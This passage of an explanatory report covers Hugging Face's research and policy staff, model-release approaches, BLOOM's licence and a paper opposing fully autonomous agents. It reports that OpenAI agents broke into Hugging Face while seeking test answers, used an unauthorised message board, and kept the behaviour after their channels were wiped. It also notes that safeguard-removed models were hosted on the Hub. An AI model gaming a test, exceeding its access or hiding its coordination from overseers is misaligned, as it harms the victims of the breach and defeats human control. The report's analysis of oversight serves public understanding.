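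These results don't show whether a model can pose an important question or found a field. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) notes that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. OpenAI described the manuscripts it released in October as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them (quoted in Reece, 2026, *AI-assisted science*). Neither fact shows that models cannot choose good questions. Laboratories like famous problems because everyone can see when a model has solved one, and nobody has an equally clear way to score a new question.

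Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing this in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. Choosing the next experiment is a small version of asking the right question, so the result counts against Wolf's claim that models are "very bad" at it. However, people still set the tasks, and AI experiments run entirely on computers, so they are much faster than most biology experiments.

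The distinction between asking and answering may also matter less to Amodei's forecast than Wolf supposes. Medicine already has plenty of good questions, such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, and a machine that could only answer them would still transform the field. Wolf could reply that such questions are too broad to work on, and that the real skill is suspecting a mechanism nobody has considered. The results in mathematics do not settle this disagreement about medicine, because a mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial.

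Wolf does not seem to have publicly revised his argument in 2026. In the July talk he discussed robots and praised Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He also described an Nvidia project in which an AI agent builds the training process for robots, and he saw this as the future of robotics development. This is compatible with the essay, since people chose the agent's goal. He has also never doubted that AI is useful to scientists. In November 2025 he named robotics and AI for science as areas where Hugging Face was expanding.

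### What follows for risk

Wolf's essay does not discuss risk, but some warnings about AI depend on the premise he disputes. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses might exist within one to two years and could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, according to Fortune (2026). If Wolf is right, such systems will probably take longer to arrive, and AI will speed up science, including AI research, less than Amodei expects. However, the TasteVal result suggests that AI research may depend more on well-chosen experiments than on an Einstein.

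AI can be misused or cause accidents without producing new science. A yes-man is ideal for someone who wants to break into a hospital's network, because they need a competent assistant that does as it is told. In one accident, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

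## Whom did Hugging Face hire for research, ethics and policy, and what did they change?

From 2021 Hugging Face hired a few researchers to work on ethics, policy and the environmental effects of AI. They helped write a licence that restricts how people may use the BLOOM language model, drafted submissions to the US government, and described the options for releasing a model, from keeping it secret to publishing everything. In 2025 four of them argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. The company has not adopted that position, and it offers free software for building agents similar to those they warned about.

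### The researchers

Hugging Face, then a company of 60 people, hired Margaret Mitchell to lead its work on data governance. She had founded Google's Ethical AI team, and Google had fired her in February 2021, a few months after her co-lead Timnit Gebru left in a dispute over a paper they had written on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021), although Silicon Republic had expected her to start in October. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gives her title as chief ethics scientist.

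Irene Solaiman had studied the gradual release of the language model GPT-2 at OpenAI, and was writing policy posts for Hugging Face by August 2022, according to her Hub profile. According to Tech Policy Press, Yacine Jernite was a researcher at Meta until 2020, then coordinated data work for BigScience and now heads Hugging Face's Machine Learning and Society team. The team formed in June 2022, as BigScience was ending, and had produced more than 60 pieces of research by October 2025, according to a post for the team's third anniversary (Hugging Face, 2025). Giada Pistilli, an ethicist, and Sasha Luccioni, the company's climate lead, helped write that post. Luccioni had earlier estimated that the electricity used to train BLOOM caused about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 50 tonnes when she included making the hardware and keeping it running between jobs.

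Luccioni has since left. In May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov announced Sustainable AI Group, which advises companies on the environmental impact of AI. She is its chief scientific officer. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on training models with human feedback, left in 2023 for the Allen Institute for AI.

Avijit Ghosh was still at Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, when Ghosh and the company's policy team published *Announcing Project ProtoStar*, about a project to make publicly funded research data usable for AI. The evidence for the others is older. The Hub listed Mitchell and Solaiman as members of the company's organisation in May 2026, and Pistilli in November 2025. Such pages can be out of date. Tech Policy Press, for example, still describes Luccioni as Hugging Face's climate lead.

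### A scale from closed to open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, begins with a conflict between two dangers. If developers keep powerful models to themselves, a few rich companies control the technology. If they publish the models, they lose most of their ability to prevent misuse. She describes six ways of releasing a model:

| Release | What outsiders get | Example |
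|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and perhaps no knowledge that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Access that grows over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own app or website | Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own programs, and sometimes a way to adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT |
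| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Releases lower in the table let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but give the developer less control. A developer that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, limit how many a user sends and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can strip out the safety filters, and the developer will probably never know. Vetting people before they download a model creates some obstacle, but Solaiman thinks it is unreliable because those people can pass on the files. Staged release can also fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

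The scale is most useful for separating downloadable models from fully open ones, which Delangue tends to conflate in his argument. Staged release fits the scale badly because it is a timetable and can end at any level of access. Developers also can't use the scale to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. This limitation mattered less in early 2023, because developers were mostly publishing small language models and keeping the powerful ones closed. Chinese companies have since released the weights of much larger models.

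All the safeguards that Delangue listed for Congress in June 2023, such as documentation and licences, are in Solaiman's paper from four months earlier. He may have taken them from her, but the company was using some of them before she wrote about them. One was the model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards while she was at Google, and Hugging Face was using them by 2020, so her idea clearly influenced the company before it hired her in 2021.

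### The restrictions on BLOOM

BLOOM's licence is better evidence of what the staff changed, since they worked on it and it applies to everyone who uses the model. It is a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people download and modify a model but sets conditions on how they use it. Jernite and Mitchell were among five people who explained the licence's approach to responsible use in a series for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Social Context in LLM Research*.

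The licence forbids 13 uses. People may not use BLOOM to break the law, exploit children, harass or impersonate anyone, or spread provable falsehoods to harm others. If they publish its text, they must say that a machine wrote it. The licence also rules out some uses that people might intend well, such as giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and predicting for the police whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. No clause mentions weapons or cyberattacks, though the ban on illegal uses would cover most such uses.

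The usual definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to exclude particular uses, so these conditions put BLOOM outside it, even though its developers published much more than most do. The staff accepted this to have some legal means of acting against misuse.

That hold is weak because the model's owner has to enforce a RAIL, and Solaiman points out that owners cannot monitor what people do with downloaded models and that lawsuits are slow and expensive. A hospital might obey the ban on medical advice because its lawyers read licences, but a criminal gang would ignore it. The licence therefore works best on organisations that are already fairly careful, though they can also do a lot of damage.

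Hugging Face has more power over the Hub, because it can delete what it hosts. Its content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the Hub held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Removing safeguards does not prove that a model is meant for crime, so the policy leaves room for judgement. In early October the company took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions were still on the Hub in November. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Skilled criminals could modify the models themselves, but ready-made versions also help people who lack the skill.

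### The case against fully autonomous agents

The staff's strongest call for restraint came in February 2025 from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The other two authors were Luccioni and Pistilli. They divide systems into five levels according to how much the model controls:

1. A simple processor produces an output that has no effect on what the program does next.
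2. A router chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out.
3. A tool-calling system chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
4. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but uses only functions that people have provided.
5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

The argument is that the risks grow as people give up more control at each level. The paper examines how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust. For example, an agent that gets an answer wrong, unlike a chatbot, also acts on it and bases further steps on it. Security changes most at the last level. Up to level four, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way to contact them that the developers didn't think of.

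Mitchell and colleagues expect autonomy to make agents more helpful and, when the agents are accurate, more efficient. But they think people can get these benefits from agents that leave a human with some control, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They ask for common labels for the levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods for checking that it stays within its limits. They do not say who should enforce a ban, or how.

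Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. It shows the danger of acting automatically on one machine's output. It is weaker evidence for human judgement on its own, because the people on duty needed other machines to find the error. A person who approves an agent's every step without independent information may add very little safety, particularly after many approvals.

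A more serious objection is that the paper defines full autonomy in two different ways. In its table of levels, any model that writes and runs code is fully autonomous. That would now include ordinary coding assistants, which millions of people use and can stop whenever they like, so a ban based on this definition would cover many useful products. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy much more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Hardly any company would say it was trying to build such a thing, and developers could still build almost anything as long as they set some constraints first.

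The two definitions lead to different conclusions about Hugging Face's own software. About a month before the paper appeared, the company released smolagents, a free library for building agents that act by writing and running code. Its listed authors include Thomas Wolf and Aymeric Roucher. The paper took its five levels from Roucher's earlier work and thanks him for contributing. Users can run the agents' code inside an isolated environment, which would satisfy the narrower definition. By the table, though, the company was distributing tools for building level-five agents while four of its researchers were arguing that nobody should develop them.

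The July 2026 breach showed that whether a boundary holds matters more than whether one exists. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). This resembles the paper's earlier warning about agents that run their own code finding breaches their developers had not foreseen. The breach also suggests a better definition, based on what an agent could do if its containment failed. Developers would have to test for that and would sometimes get it wrong.

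Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, reads the same events as a case of obedience. The agents had no goals of their own and broke out to complete an assigned task more fully, so whoever set the task remains responsible. The agents had also learned some of this behaviour earlier, while solving training tasks, and it persisted after OpenAI wiped their communication channels. His account fits the facts well, but it doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues' paper. They also doubt that AI systems have intentions, and their argument applies to any system that can do a great deal before anyone intervenes, including an obedient agent with a badly chosen goal.

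### What the company asked governments for

Staff have the most direct influence when they write in the company's name. Solaiman's profile lists two such submissions. The first, from 2022, was about a planned national research resource for AI. The second, from June 2023, was about how to hold AI developers accountable, and went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecoms policy. In it, Hugging Face stressed documentation and transparency and asked the government to draw on many kinds of expertise.

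In July 2023 Hugging Face joined GitHub, Creative Commons and three other organisations in a paper on the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. The six organisations made five requests, including that the law make clear that putting open-source components in a public repository would not by itself create regulatory duties, allow limited testing in real conditions, and set proportionate rules for large general-purpose models. They supported regulating AI's risks but worried that rules designed for big companies would overburden volunteers and small laboratories.

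The final Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is close to what the six organisations wanted. But the French, German and Italian governments were also pressing for lighter rules on general-purpose models, so the result does not show that Hugging Face changed the law.

It is also hard to tell how much Hugging Face influenced policy in Washington. It was one of many organisations that replied when the NTIA asked for comments on open-weight models in 2024. That July the agency advised against restricting such models for the time being, but recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. In March 2025 Hugging Face sent the White House proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. It asked for support for open science and open-source AI, more attention to small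 and efficient models, and security based on systems that outsiders can inspect. It argued that organisations with sensitive data benefit from running open-weight models on machines cut off from the internet. Its own investigators had a similar reason for using an open model after the 2026 breach. The Action Plan did encourage open models, but Meta and others wanted that as well.

Hugging Face said little about catastrophic risk in these requests. Neither the five requests from 2023 nor the three from 2025 included a point at which a model would become too dangerous to release. By contrast, the AI Act places extra duties on the most powerful models, and the NTIA wanted the government to be ready to restrict open weights later. Hugging Face gave officials good reasons not to burden harmless projects, but much less help in deciding how to handle dangerous ones.

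In 2026 the company's public position came mainly from Delangue. The company backed the July letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* that Delangue argued in September, two months after the breach, that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI. That is hard to reconcile with his August request for a new legal duty to report attacks by agents, unless he regards the duty as a small addition to those laws.

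### Where staff and founders differ

Staff and founders agree on many issues. Solaiman puts concentration of power first among the things a developer should consider, and Delangue shares that concern. Both want documentation and outside scrutiny. Ghosh co-wrote a paper on letting outsiders report flaws in AI systems, listed on Hugging Face's *Project Protostar* page, and Delangue's demand that OpenAI publish its agents' traces rests on the same idea. This agreement doesn't show who persuaded whom, since people who believe in openness are more likely to take a job at Hugging Face.

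They disagree more about regulation. Solaiman wrote that policymakers "must mandate safety where possible and technically feasible", and suggested that the law could require documentation and audits for high-risk releases. She also thought that waiting for long-term evidence was not feasible with powerful systems. Someone could hold these views and support the July 2026 letter, since requiring audits would not ban those releases. But Solaiman asked governments to act before they were certain, while the letter asked them to hold back.

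The difference is sharper on agents. With his dishwasher comparison, Delangue assumes that people can sensibly leave agents to run by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues warn against this trust because people stop checking a system that is usually right. Delangue blames engineering mistakes for the breach, whereas Mitchell and colleagues see the amount of control people hand over as a danger in itself. Wolf is enthusiastic about agents in robotics. The founders' public statements contain nothing like the paper's proposed limit.

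The staff have still written more about present harms than about catastrophe. One of the Machine Learning and Society team's principles is "Start from the AI we see", which Hugging Face's anniversary post explains as choosing research questions from what people are doing on the Hub. This keeps the research close to real users and suits subjects such as bias, privacy and energy use, but it is a poor way to find dangers that no model on the Hub poses yet. The paper on agents goes furthest beyond present uses. It discusses missile systems and loss of human life, and argues that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can.

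Lambert, who no longer works for the company, combines the two outlooks in a way few of its current leaders do in public. In November 2026 he wrote that a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if". But he opposes hasty rules because he thinks shutting down open models would concentrate power and reduce safety research, and that this damage would be far harder to reverse than to cause.
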